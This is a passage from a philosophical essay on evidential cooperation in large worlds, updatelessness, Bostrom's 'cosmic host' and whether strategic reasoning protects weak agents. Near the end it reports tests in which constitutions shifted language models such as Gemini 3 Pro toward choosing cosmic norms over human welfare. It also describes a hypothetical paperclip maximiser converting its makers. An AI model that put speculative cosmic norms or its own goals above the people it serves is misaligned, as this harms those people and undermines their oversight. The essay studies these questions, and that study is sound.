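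Cooperation may also benefit some agents at the expense of others. In a game of Finnveden's, each of two players can press a button that takes $1 from herself and $1 from a third player and gives $3 to her partner. If both press, each partner gains $2 and the third player loses $2. Compensating him in full would leave the partners with less than $2 each, and they don't need to include him if each sees her own choice as evidence about her partner's. He is in much the same position as Cal, whose consent Ann and Ben didn't need.

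### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist rejects the first step of the argument. Nothing she does affects distant agents, so by her standards she gives something up to help them and gets nothing in return. This view has substantial support among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers gave the answer that causal decision theory recommends to Newcomb's problem, the case of the predictor and the box, and about 20 per cent gave the opposite answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to give the causal answer.

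A causal reasoner would arrange to cooperate in one kind of case. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and make her play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, she would commit today to cooperating, because her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But agents in distant parts of the universe aren't copies of her future self, so no commitment she makes now can affect them.

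Someone unsure about decision theory may still have reason to cooperate. Treutlein mentions an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that even a small credence in evidential decision theory might be enough, because far more is at stake if a choice is evidence about what countless other agents do. This argument requires comparing stakes across rival theories of rationality, and someone who follows it may act on a theory she thinks is probably false. It also gives an agent certain of causal decision theory no reason to cooperate. ECL depends on a disputed premise about rational choice, though unlike Scanlon's contractualism it needs no moral premise.

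### Correlation across different values

Evidential reasoners might worry that their choices correlate only with those of near copies, who would mostly share their values and so have little to trade. Oesterheld replies that agents with the same decision theory can have all kinds of values, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests. The argument for ECL doesn't depend on an agent's values, so a suffering reducer and a paperclip maximiser could both follow it.

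DiGiovanni (2025) raises a subtler version of the worry in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This could be true even if everyone accepted the same abstract argument, because agents must still judge whether cooperating is worth what they would give up, and those who would give up the same thing are more likely to reach the same judgment.

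This would make Finnveden's condition much harder to meet. If each side's correlation with the other side were a tenth as strong as its correlation with its own side, the product of $e_A$ and $e_B$ would have to exceed 100. If it were a hundredth as strong, the product would have to exceed 10,000. Even if the suffering reducer and the art lover could each do 100 times as much for the other's goal as for her own, they would then only break even. Everyday differences between projects would give them no reason to cooperate.

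Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these ratios. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that evidential reasoners will seek evidence about whether their correlations are strong enough for a deal, provided it takes few resources to get. But they would have to avoid learning what the others had actually decided, since that would put them in the position of the player who met the postal worker.

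Some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what a given agent does. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, and notes that it can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same, so the members of a large group can't all be strongly opposed to one another, though they can all be strongly correlated.

### Guessing what strangers want

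Even a willing cooperator has to know what would help. If only a tenth of the help that agents send is useful to its recipients, that tenth must bring ten times the benefit to justify what the senders give up. When agents' decisions match 80 per cent of the time, the required benefit rises from 1.67 times what the sender gives up to nearly 17 times.

Oesterheld thinks people can make some educated guesses about what distant cooperators value. These cooperators must care about what happens far away from them, which rules out many purely local preferences. Many of them probably evolved, so biological and cultural evolution offer clues to their values. Someone who can't guess much more can still follow rules of thumb, such as giving up a resource that is mildly useful to her but very valuable to other common value systems, or favouring projects that serve many values at once. Oesterheld also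 suggests leaving most of the work to wiser successors, including future AI systems, and trying to ensure that they reason well about cooperation.

These guesses favour agents with common and predictable goals. Someone might give equal weight to every cooperator and still do nothing for a being that only wants pebbles arranged a certain way, because she would never think of that goal. More research would help, but research on Earth cannot reveal what a particular agent wants if no signal can travel between us and it.

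### Who takes part

Oesterheld points out that acting for a certain reason is evidence only about agents who could act for the same reason. For example, it would be pointless to cooperate superrationally with 19 people known to laugh at superrationality. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) therefore gives agents a reason to help others who reason superrationally, whatever their bodies or origins, if those others care about distant events and have goals that someone could guess. It doesn't give them a reason to help causal decision theorists, even kind and intelligent ones.

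A weak reasoner might be included in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and Oesterheld argues that cooperators should help even those who can never help them back. Infants and bears can't take part, so they can benefit from ECL only if some participants want them to. Those participants could live anywhere in the universe, but how much help the animals get depends on how many distant cooperators care about animals.

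## Helping weaker agents who can never repay

The spacefaring visitors have nothing to gain from the planet's inhabitants. But there may be a third civilisation that could do to the visitors what they are thinking of doing to the inhabitants. If that civilisation reasons as the visitors do, the visitors' choice is evidence about how it would treat them. This is probably the strongest strategic argument for sparing the weak, because it doesn't require the weak to offer or threaten anything.

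The computer scientist Gary Drescher developed the argument in chapter 7 of *Good and Real* (2006). Oesterheld later applied it to agents throughout the universe.

### Drescher's argument

Drescher thinks it can make sense to act for the sake of something the action doesn't cause. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he imagines a deterministic universe and asks whether its state a billion years ago, together with the laws of physics, implied that his right hand would be up now. If he wants it to have implied this, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change the past, but if he raises his hand, the past state must have implied that he would. Drescher calls this non-causal link between an action and a desired state of affairs a subjunctive means-end relation, as Clark explains in a review titled *Good and Real*.

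Drescher finds the same link between rational players in the prisoner's dilemma, which is essentially Hofstadter's argument for cooperating, and he adds that the person who helps me need not be the person I help. My decision about how to treat one person may match a different person's decision about how to treat me, even if that person never learns what I did.

Drescher thinks this holds even when I already know that the other person has helped me. He compares it to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box contains a thousand dollars. A predictor puts a million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. Drescher says the agent should leave the thousand even when it can see the million, since agents who would take both boxes never see a million. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that a stronger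 one has already spared should still spare a weaker one.

Another review, *Good and Real* (2009), accepts Drescher's conclusions but questions why a subjunctive relation should count for more than a correlation unless it is actually causal. Drescher admits in the talk that he has no precise theory of subjunctive relations. He also assumes perfectly rational agents who know that the others are rational, and he leaves open whether the argument works for other agents. Oesterheld's appeal to similarity avoids that assumption.

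### From a circle to a ladder

Oesterheld uses a series of games to show how help can go in one direction. In the donation circle, six people each choose once, without communicating, between giving $5 to the next person in the circle and taking $2 for themselves. Nobody can directly repay the person who helps them, but everyone gets $5 if they all give and $2 if they all take the money.

If they played many times, selfish players could sustain giving by copying the person before them. But a refusal would have to pass through four others before it reached the person before the refuser, and any one of them could break the chain. Correlation doesn't depend on the length of the chain. If a player thinks the person before her will match her choice with probability $r$, she expects $5r$ dollars from giving and $2+5(1-r)$ from taking. Giving is better when $r$ is above 70 per cent.

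The donation ladder has the same payoffs, but the players are in a line. Nobody can help the first player, and the last has nobody to help. The players don't know their positions. Repeating the game would no longer help selfish players, because nothing they do can affect anyone above them. A superrational player still has reason to give. If there are 100 players and they all choose alike, giving comes with a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5, so she can expect $4.95 from giving and only $2 from taking.

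More generally, suppose there is a probability $q$ that someone is above her, and that her giving makes that person more likely to give by $d$. Giving is better if

$$5qd>2.$$

The person below her doesn't appear in this condition, except as the recipient of the $5.

### Knowing one's position

Now suppose the players know their positions. The first player knows that nobody above her can help her, so she takes the $2. The second can work this out, so she no longer sees her own giving as evidence that the first will give, and she takes the $2 as well. The third player expects this and does the same, as does everyone below her. Player 42 takes the money only because of what she expects the 41 people above her to do. Everyone ends up with $2, and only the first player is better off than if they had all given.

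The same kind of reasoning implies that selfish players should never cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they know which round is the last, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. In the ladder, the unravelling requires each player to be confident that those above her have followed the reasoning to the end. Oesterheld suggests that players far from the top might do better not to think about it. Player 42 could observe that player 41 is in almost the same position, and give. This might work for people who find long chains of reasoning tiring, but it is awkward advice for a theory of rational choice to give. A civilisation able to cross interstellar space would probably follow the reasoning to its end at once.

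### Updatelessness

Before learning their positions, all the players would gladly have committed to giving. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, so it acts as if it had made that commitment.

An updateless agent still responds to information. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. Someone choosing a policy in advance would choose to throw away foul apples, so the updateless agent throws this one away, as anyone else would.

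The difference appears in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100, but an updateless agent still pays because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

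In a ladder of 100 people who know their positions, a player choosing a policy beforehand could compare these:

| Policy | Player 1 | Player 2 | Players 3 to 99 | Player 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |
| Everyone gives | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| All but the first give | $2 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.92 |
| All but the last give | $0 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $4.97 |

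Exempting the first player lowers the average, because she gains $2 and the second player loses $5. Exempting the last player raises it, since she has nobody to help. An updateless first player therefore gives, so the unravelling never starts.

She also ends up with nothing, and might reasonably ask why she should care about a policy that would have served her well in some other position. Oesterheld's main answer is that she would have committed to it if she had thought about decision theory in time. This has some force for an agent that was once unsure of its position, but much less for one that has always known it was first. Oesterheld mentions arguments for updatelessness that don't depend on earlier commitment, but describes them as less obvious and less well established.

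### Meeting a weaker civilisation

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a case much like the visitors'. Civilisations have developed at different times on different planets, and most of them hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. The leader of one civilisation finds another suffering from diseases that the leader's technology could instantly cure. The leader's advisers point out that the other civilisation's defences are very weak and recommend destroying it for its resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader has good reason to refuse if the civilisations' decisions correlate strongly enough.

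Suppose the planet's resources are worth 1 unit to the visitors, everything they already have is worth 1,000, and sparing the inhabitants makes a stronger civilisation 10 percentage points more likely to spare the visitors if it ever has them at its mercy. If the probability of such a meeting is $q$, sparing the inhabitants is worth $1000\times0.1\times q$, or $100q$ units, which is more than the planet is worth if $q$ is above 1 per cent. The inhabitants can then be safe even if they can't inflict any losses on an attacker, whereas when they had to bargain for their safety, they could keep only half the value of the losses they could inflict.

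The same reasoning could support curing their diseases, if that took few resources and the visitors would want similar help from a stronger civilisation. But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If agents with different values correlate only weakly, as DiGiovanni suspects, then 10 percentage points is a high estimate. At a tenth of a percentage point, the visitors would break even only if they were certain to meet a stronger civilisation.

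It also matters that nobody knows who is strongest. Oesterheld notes that this gives civilisations a reason to hide, because one that hides can expect others like it to do the same. If they all displayed their power instead, the strongest would learn that it had nobody to fear.

### Simulated worlds

People who run a simulated world have almost complete power over anyone living in it. The inhabitants can do little in return beyond changing how the simulation turns out or how much computing it needs.

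Oesterheld discusses a proposal by the writer Paul Almond that a civilisation could create many simulations and treat their inhabitants kindly, perhaps giving them an afterlife. This would be evidence that other civilisations do the same, and therefore that the civilisation is itself living in a simulation whose creators treat it kindly. Almond also suggests that a civilisation that would hate to be in a simulation could refuse to create any, as evidence that others refuse too.

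If civilisations can run vastly more simulations than there are unsimulated civilisations, almost everyone is in a simulation, whatever any one civilisation decides. Refusing to create simulations would then give anyone little reassurance that they are not simulated themselves. But they would have a stronger reason to treat simulated people well, because they would almost certainly be in a simulation run by someone else.

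### An agent sure of being at the top

Any agent might be in a simulation, so it is hard for one to be sure that nobody more powerful exists. In the visitors' case, a 1 per cent chance was enough. But an agent might think even 1 per cent is too high an estimate, or have no idea whether its simulators would reason as it does.

An agent that is certain it is at the top may still spare the weak if it is updateless. If it isn't updateless and cares only about its own region, this argument gives it no reason to spare them.

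Even the strongest agent in a region may have a reason to help weaker agents if its goals extend beyond that region, because its values may not be in power elsewhere. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. Luca thinks there are universes made entirely of computation, whose inhabitants reason well but feel nothing. They can do nothing for him in their worlds, but he can promote their values in his own with little effort. Oesterheld thinks he should, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will promote Luca's values.

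A paperclip maximiser that rules its region could reason similarly. There may be weak paperclip maximisers elsewhere, at the mercy of agents with other goals. If it leaves its weak neighbours some resources, it can expect strong agents that think like it to be more likely to do the same for those distant maximisers. Bostrom's sand-counter lacks this reason to help, because its goal doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere.

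Unusual reasoning can also remove the incentive to cooperate. *Acausal trade*, a post about mutually beneficial deals between agents who can't interact but can predict one another, describes a group with a shared goal in which one person will decide how to use everything the group has. By coincidence, that person's reasoning is unconnected to everyone else's. Distant partners know only what such groups are generally like, so they can't allow for this coincidence, and the person in charge can keep everything without affecting what the partners do. The group couldn't plan to exploit this by choosing an unusual leader, because the choice would then no longer be a coincidence. A supreme ruler who reasoned unusually enough would be equally free to ignore the weak.

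### Who can be left out

Oesterheld thinks cooperators can safely exclude one group, the agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Each cooperator knows this rule will never exclude her, so she loses nothing if others follow it.

The ladder shows why they would prefer it. Suppose it is very long, bears who never give anything occupy a random tenth of the places, and every player can see who is below her. If the other players give to everyone, each can expect 90 per cent of $5, or $4.50. If they give only to fellow cooperators, each still expects $4.50 from above, but also keeps $2 whenever a bear is below her, which raises the average to $4.70. The bears then receive nothing from above, and no cooperator is worse off. Updateless players would also choose this rule, as long as they knew that they weren't bears.

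Weak reasoners do much better under this rule than under Gauthier's theory. The planet's inhabitants qualify if they reason superrationally, even if their defences are weak and their goals seem pointless. But being able to reason and keep promises isn't enough to qualify. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. This argument gives nobody a reason to help her, though she may be as conscious as anyone and suffer as much.

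It isn't clear how many humans would qualify. When Hofstadter tried a version of the donation game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Some of the six who cooperated did so for reasons other than superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld also cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 97 per cent of participants defected after learning that the other player had defected, 84 per cent after learning that the other player had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know. The lower rate is what one would expect if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that most people don't reason superrationally in everyday life, in which case strict visitors could exclude most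 of humanity.

The visitors might have reason to be more lenient. Oesterheld imagines superrational agents who cooperate only with their neighbours because their simple universe gives them no evidence that other universes exist. He thinks better-informed agents should still help them, because everyone is probably unaware of some agents they could help. This would protect inhabitants who already cooperated superrationally among themselves and had never heard of the visitors' theories, but not Alice, who understands the argument and rejects it.

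Animals still depend on cooperators who happen to value them, but infants are in a better position. Drescher and Oesterheld both point out that each of a person's successive selves can help later ones but can never be repaid by them. Adults who care for infants are likewise helping people who may become cooperators, and the adults once needed such care themselves. The same reasoning could extend to future generations, but not to cows, which won't grow into cooperators.

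Oesterheld doesn't think this is a satisfactory boundary for morality. He says he cares about young children, animals and causal decision theorists for their own sake, and concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality differ strongly on who matters.

### Whether stronger agents would draw the same line

Oesterheld warns against excluding anyone else. If the visitors decide to help only civilisations that can travel between stars, a stronger civilisation might help only those that can travel between galaxies. The two rules differ in detail, but both come from looking for a boundary that includes the agent drawing it. The visitors would be making the same mistake as Dennis, who wanted everyone to cooperate except people called Dennis.

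Excluding bears may seem just as risky. A much stronger agent might think of human reasoning roughly as humans think of a bear's. For example, it might count as real cooperators only agents that can prove theorems about each other's programs. Oesterheld accepts that both superrationality and correlation come in degrees, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. Perhaps humans should protect bears in the hope that stronger agents will protect humans.

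But this insurance works only if the stronger agent's decisions correlate with human ones, because otherwise human kindness to bears is no evidence that the stronger agent will be kind to humans. And if the decisions do correlate, humans already count as cooperators and don't need the wider rule.

In an intermediate case, the stronger agent might reason much as humans do about how to treat the weak, but use a crude test that mistakes humans for non-cooperators. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that humans will one day be at the mercy of such an agent, and that if humans protect all sentient beings, the agent is 10 percentage points more likely to do the same. If humans value what they stand to lose at 1,000 units, protecting all sentient beings is worth 5 units to them. They could get much of that benefit while giving up less by protecting only beings that might plausibly be cooperators.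 This could help apes or elephants, but probably not chickens.

### Treating inferiors as one would want superiors to treat oneself

A simpler rule would be to treat weaker agents as you would want stronger agents to treat you. This resembles the Golden Rule, which Drescher thought his argument could help to justify, and it doesn't mention reasoning. A paperclip maximiser that followed it literally might give weaker agents paperclips even if this harmed them. Oesterheld's version avoids this problem by asking cooperators to treat others as those others would like.

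A harder problem is that the rule doesn't determine who counts as an inferior. Suppose a human wants stronger agents to spare her. She would be safe if they spared all weaker beings, or only those that can suffer, or, provided she reasons superrationally, only those that reason that way. She can therefore follow the third version, sincerely wish her superiors to follow it too, and still do nothing for bears. A paperclip maximiser that feels nothing would be worse off under the second version, because it would have to protect bears and get no protection in return.

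Kant's test, whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle, faces a similar difficulty, because the result depends on how one describes the principle. Oesterheld thinks there is at least a correct answer in principle about which agents' choices are correlated, even if nobody can yet work it out. But an agent would learn from that answer only whose choices are correlated with its own. A bear makes no such choices, and the agent has no strategic reason to prefer a rule that includes bears unless it values them or has to choose the rule without knowing whether it is a bear itself.

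## Norms that distant civilisations might share

Anyone who wants to cooperate with a particular distant stranger has to guess what the stranger values and what terms it would accept. A norm that many civilisations share may be easier to guess, because it depends only on what they have in common. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that such norms matter more than any single acausal trade. He expected them to include respect for boundaries, such as those around a body, a home or a country. Respect for boundaries might protect the planet's inhabitants, even though they have very little to bargain with.

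Critch also warned against assuming that AI systems would automatically discover and obey these norms. Commenters objected that nobody had a mathematical model showing that civilisations would settle on respect for boundaries, and that the norms they did settle on might favour the powerful.

### Guessing what everyone would say

*Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* (2026), an essay that its author connects with acausal normalcy, explains how strangers might agree on a norm without talking. It starts with a type of puzzle studied by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where, and the phone network is down. Many people would try the Eiffel Tower. If ten strangers are trying to join them, the Eiffel Tower is an even safer guess, because a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's. As people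 become more confident that others will be there, more of them think the walk is worth it, which further increases everyone's confidence.

If 60 per cent of civilisations are inclined to call some act bad, there is about a 98 per cent chance that most of a random sample of 101 are. If they can all tell which way the majority leans and all want to give the same answer, nearly all of them will say "bad".

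The essay applies this to moral questions. It defines a behaviour as Schelling-good on the largest scale if members of every plausible kind of civilisation would call it good when all trying to give the most common answer. A behaviour might meet this definition without being good.

The main example is stealing. Members of a civilisation can't plan far ahead if others may take their resources, and they would have to use much of what they have to guard the rest. Even a cell would die if its biochemical pathways interfered with one another too much. There is no equally simple argument that stealing is good. Anyone who considers whether stealing is good or bad can notice this and expect others to notice it, so "stealing is bad" is the obvious answer to give. A civilisation that bans theft at home but plunders its neighbours could reach the same answer, since it already knows why groups need the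 rule.

The essay's author stresses that recognising a norm is different from obeying it. The norm is also fairly weak, because it counts theft against a plan without ruling the plan out. The visitors could agree that nearly every civilisation would call taking the planet theft, and still take it. They would have a strategic reason not to only if they expected someone to enforce the norm, or if they saw their own obedience as evidence that stronger civilisations will obey it too, as in evidential cooperation.

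One commenter doubted that every civilisation would even say that stealing is wrong. The commenter often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources. A civilisation of countless agents serving one central superintelligence might do this to its members all the time. It might also have conquered its planet, and might think stealing is efficient or never consider the matter. The essay's author replied that if a larger system constantly takes what one of its parts produces, it is odd to call that part an agent in its own right. This reply preserves the norm but leaves the part unprotected, because nobody can steal from something that doesn't count as a separate party.

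Many weak beings live inside someone else's boundaries, as chickens do within a farmer's fence and simulated people do on their creators' computers. A norm against crossing boundaries might forbid outsiders to rescue them. Civilisations that met in space could probably check on each other only near their borders, so they would struggle to enforce norms about how each treats the weak beings deep inside its territory.

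The argument about stealing doesn't extend easily to cruelty either. Constant theft may cause a civilisation to collapse, but keeping chickens in crowded sheds gives it cheap food. Another comment on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal* suggests that civilisations are more likely to extend their norms to distant strangers if power is widely distributed. If one party controls everything at home, it may never have needed norms for dealing with outsiders.

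### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, people running a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in so many ways.

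Distant civilisations might share norms because their values converged as they developed. For example, advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might all end up with similar values. Even AI systems that didn't turn out as their makers intended may mostly have gone wrong in the same direction. Civilisations with different values could develop norms through direct contact, or by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. Even enemies might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbiter strong enough to make them stop.

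Bostrom gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that what happens to us, or to things we care about, may depend on whether we comply. This could be true even if the host never deals with us directly. Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, imagines a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. The worker should still consider what the senior manager wants, because the senior manager's wishes affect how the junior manager will react.

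He suggests three possible sources of moral reasons. The host's norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. We might also owe the host's members respect, as a traveller owes respect to the others in her sleeping compartment who want the window open, even if she is strong enough to keep it shut. Or the host's members might know more about right and wrong than we do, as they presumably do about almost everything else.

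Only the prudential reason could motivate Bostrom's sand-counter. Bostrom similarly expects superintelligent AI systems to comply with cosmic norms as far as it is prudent, but they would need moral motives to go further. He adds that some prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have, as when the first player on the donation ladder learns that nobody is above her.

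Bostrom concludes that we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates widely and respects the host's norms. He also suggests that the host may care how we reached that decision, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". If so, the host might not be impressed by a civilisation that chose to be kind through strategic calculation.

The case for deferring to a host works only if advanced civilisations are rational in some recognisable sense and at least some of them can coordinate across enormous distances. They must also have stable preferences about places they don't control. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to find out what those preferences are. Each assumption depends on the ones before it, and any could fail. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, for example,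 or care only about their own regions.

A rule that everyone obeys may still not be a norm. The parties to a norm expect one another to comply and can hold one another to it. If a rule exists only because a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself, it is a form of domination, as when Athens demanded that Melos submit. If one member of the host were far stronger than all the others, the host's "norms" might just be that member's orders. Weaker civilisations would have a prudential reason to obey them, but it is much harder to see why they would have a moral one.

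### Who gets a vote

Even a genuine norm has to weigh different parties' preferences somehow, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. Bostrom lists several possibilities, including one vote per person, country, civilisation, joule of free energy (energy that can do useful work) or int8 operation (a simple calculation of the kind AI chips do). Older or more powerful civilisations might get more votes, as might those with certain kinds of preferences. He thinks we shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

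The choice could decide whether the planet's inhabitants survive. Suppose 1 billion visitors control 99.9 per cent of the energy and 9 billion inhabitants control the rest. The planet also has 90 billion animals. The last row of this table shows a scheme that isn't on Bostrom's list.

| Weighting | Visitors | Inhabitants | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| One civilisation, one vote | 50% | 50% | 0% |
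| One joule, one vote | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One sentient being, one vote | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Suppose that, on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, taking the planet would raise the visitors from 0.99 to 1 and lower the inhabitants from 1 to 0. A norm that maximises the weighted sum of the two sides' satisfaction permits the conquest only if the visitors have more than 100 times the inhabitants' weight. The norm therefore forbids the conquest if weight is assigned per person or per civilisation, but permits it if weight is assigned per joule of energy, because the visitors then have 999 times the inhabitants' weight.

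The animals have no weight in the first three schemes, so they depend on voters who care about them. If each sentient being had a vote, the animals would outweigh everyone else, and the inhabitants might have to give up farming. Somebody would still have to decide what the animals wanted. Schemes that count individuals also favour anyone who can create more of them. If digital people counted, a civilisation that could create a trillion of them would easily outvote the inhabitants.

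The strongest parties have little strategic reason to accept a scheme that ignores strength, unless they are unsure of staying strong. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. His earlier draft makes this seem likely, since it describes norms developing through agreements in which powerful individuals and coalitions have more say. He asks whether his account comes too close to the view that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", a line Thucydides gave the Athenians at Melos.

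Bostrom describes several ways the weak could come to be protected. Protective norms can come out of struggles among the strong, as when one elite faction makes a deal with ordinary people to defeat another. Powerful people who care about the weak can use their influence to get such norms adopted, or can help the weak directly. A community might also extend its concern to beings that had no part in making its norms, by generalising from the beings that did or by adopting a rule that everyone's welfare counts.

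All of this could happen, and some of it has on Earth. But these answers rely on compassion, on the way people happen to generalise, or on the weak being useful allies. Ordinary people are worth making a deal with because they can help fight a rival, which chickens can't do.

Bostrom also considers whether mistreating the powerless would be permissible if our norms had included "might makes right". He thinks it might not be, because our word "permissible" may refer to the standards we actually have, so people with other norms would mean something else by it. This may settle how we should describe such a world, but the weak people in it would be no better off.

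He thinks a future with some concern for the weak would be much less bleak than one with none, and hopes that a modest amount would be enough for all lesser beings. He suggests that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed indoors is to cooperate with "the great unknown". The rescue takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that cosmic cooperation works might justify it. The same argument would support large sacrifices for bees only if that chance were much larger.

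### A minimal set of norms

One researcher who has examined Bostrom's proposal suggests five norms that might hold among very different civilisations:

- Keep an accurate picture of the world and avoid deceiving yourself.
- Give some moral weight to every being whose interests matter morally, and more weight when more is at stake.
- Give priority to preventing extreme suffering.
- Look for compromises with other agents in proportion to how strongly your decisions are linked to theirs.
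- Prefer choices that can be reversed, and avoid destroying things of value for ever.

The researcher describes these as the minimum that any rational agent facing uncertainty in a large universe would have instrumental reasons to adopt. This is plausible for the first norm, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, and for the fourth if evidential cooperation works. Caution also helps most agents, but they will disagree about what is valuable. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might see nothing wrong with irreversibly turning a forest into paperclips.

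The second norm comes closest to cosmopolitan concern, but it is much harder to justify in this way. It requires agents to give weight to beings whose interests matter morally, and the sand-counter doesn't think anyone's interests matter morally. Evidential cooperation protects such beings only as far as cooperators already value them. If agents with a tenth of the total weight care about chickens and nobody else does, chickens count for a tenth as much in the common standard as they do to those agents.

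The researcher supports impartiality mainly by arguing that human philosophy has moved towards wider moral concern and that other cooperative civilisations might do the same. But human sympathy may have driven that change, and other civilisations may lack sympathy. The priority on preventing suffering rests on separate moral arguments about how bad suffering is compared with how good pleasure is. The researcher acknowledges that these arguments are disputed and that people who reject them may drop the norm. Impartial concern for all sentient beings is therefore an assumption behind this set of norms, not a result of the strategic argument.

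### Tests on language models

The same researcher also tested whether language models could be led to favour cosmic norms, and published the results as *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and a constitution is a document that describes how an AI system should behave. The test started with a 37-clause constitution based on one that the AI company Anthropic had published. Language models played six delegates, who proposed changes to each clause. Five represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Buddhist philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Another model then combined the proposals into a single constitution, assuming either a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance that a cosmic host existed.

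The researcher next used language models to write 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the researcher designed the dilemmas so that cosmic-host reasoning and ordinary AI alignment reasoning would lead to different choices. The tested models chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. They did this with and without a constitution in the prompt, usually three times for each dilemma.

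Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent constitution raised this to 35 per cent, while the 10 per cent constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cosmic option 7 per cent of the time without a constitution and only 10 per cent with the 90 per cent version. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, but most of that shift went to reducing suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which already strongly favoured reducing suffering, chose the cosmic option less often than before.

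With 30 dilemmas and three runs, a change of 3 points is only about three answers out of 90, so the small differences mean little. Gemini's change of 17 points is about 15 answers, but it is unclear whether Gemini was responding to the constitution's reasoning or to its science-fiction language. To test this, the researcher wrote a version without aliens, simulations or human welfare that kept only the reasoning about which policies agents should adopt. This moved Gemini 3 Pro further, by 25 points, so the science-fiction language can't be the whole explanation. But this version also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which could account for some of the difference.

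The 90 per cent constitution also changed how the models answered a separate set of questions about cases like Newcomb's problem, moving Gemini 3 Pro towards evidential decision theory by 29 points and Opus 4.5 by 12. Opus 4.5 chose the cosmic option only slightly more often, so a model can shift towards evidential reasoning without giving much more weight to a cosmic host.

We can't learn from these tests what distant civilisations would agree on, because all the models were trained on human writing and any agreement among them could come from human ethics. But the results illustrate how concern for the weak can enter a supposedly strategic argument. In a dilemma called Empathy Engine, a machine serves cosmic coordination while trillions of simulated agents suffer intensely. Several models that had chosen to keep it running switched to preventing the suffering when given the 90 per cent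 constitution. Their explanations cited the constitution's rule that preventing severe harm comes first, so they didn't have to derive that priority from anything about the cosmic host.

A reasoning version of the Chinese model Qwen did produce a strategic argument, writing that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination. That might be true if enough of those agents cared about suffering or feared being simulated themselves. But paperclip maximisers that felt nothing could tolerate it and have just as much reason to trust one another.

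## The case that strategic reasoning gives the powerless nothing

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks that people who expect it to make agents kind have misunderstood it. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), he considers what a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would do with the humans who built it. He agrees that the maximiser would cooperate with another reasoner whose choice depended on its own, because it would get more paperclips that way. But it would also get more paperclips by turning its makers into paperclips, and the theory doesn't make it care about them.

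### The rock marked "cooperate"

Suppose someone puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, and lets an agent take either or both. Nobody has tried to predict the agent's choice, so a functional decision theorist takes both. In Newcomb's problem, the million is there only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand, so the same agent leaves it. The predictor needn't be very accurate, but there has to be some link between the choice and the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, leaving the thousand is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars on average and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000(1-p)+1{,}000$, so leaving it is better when $p$ is above 50.05 per cent.

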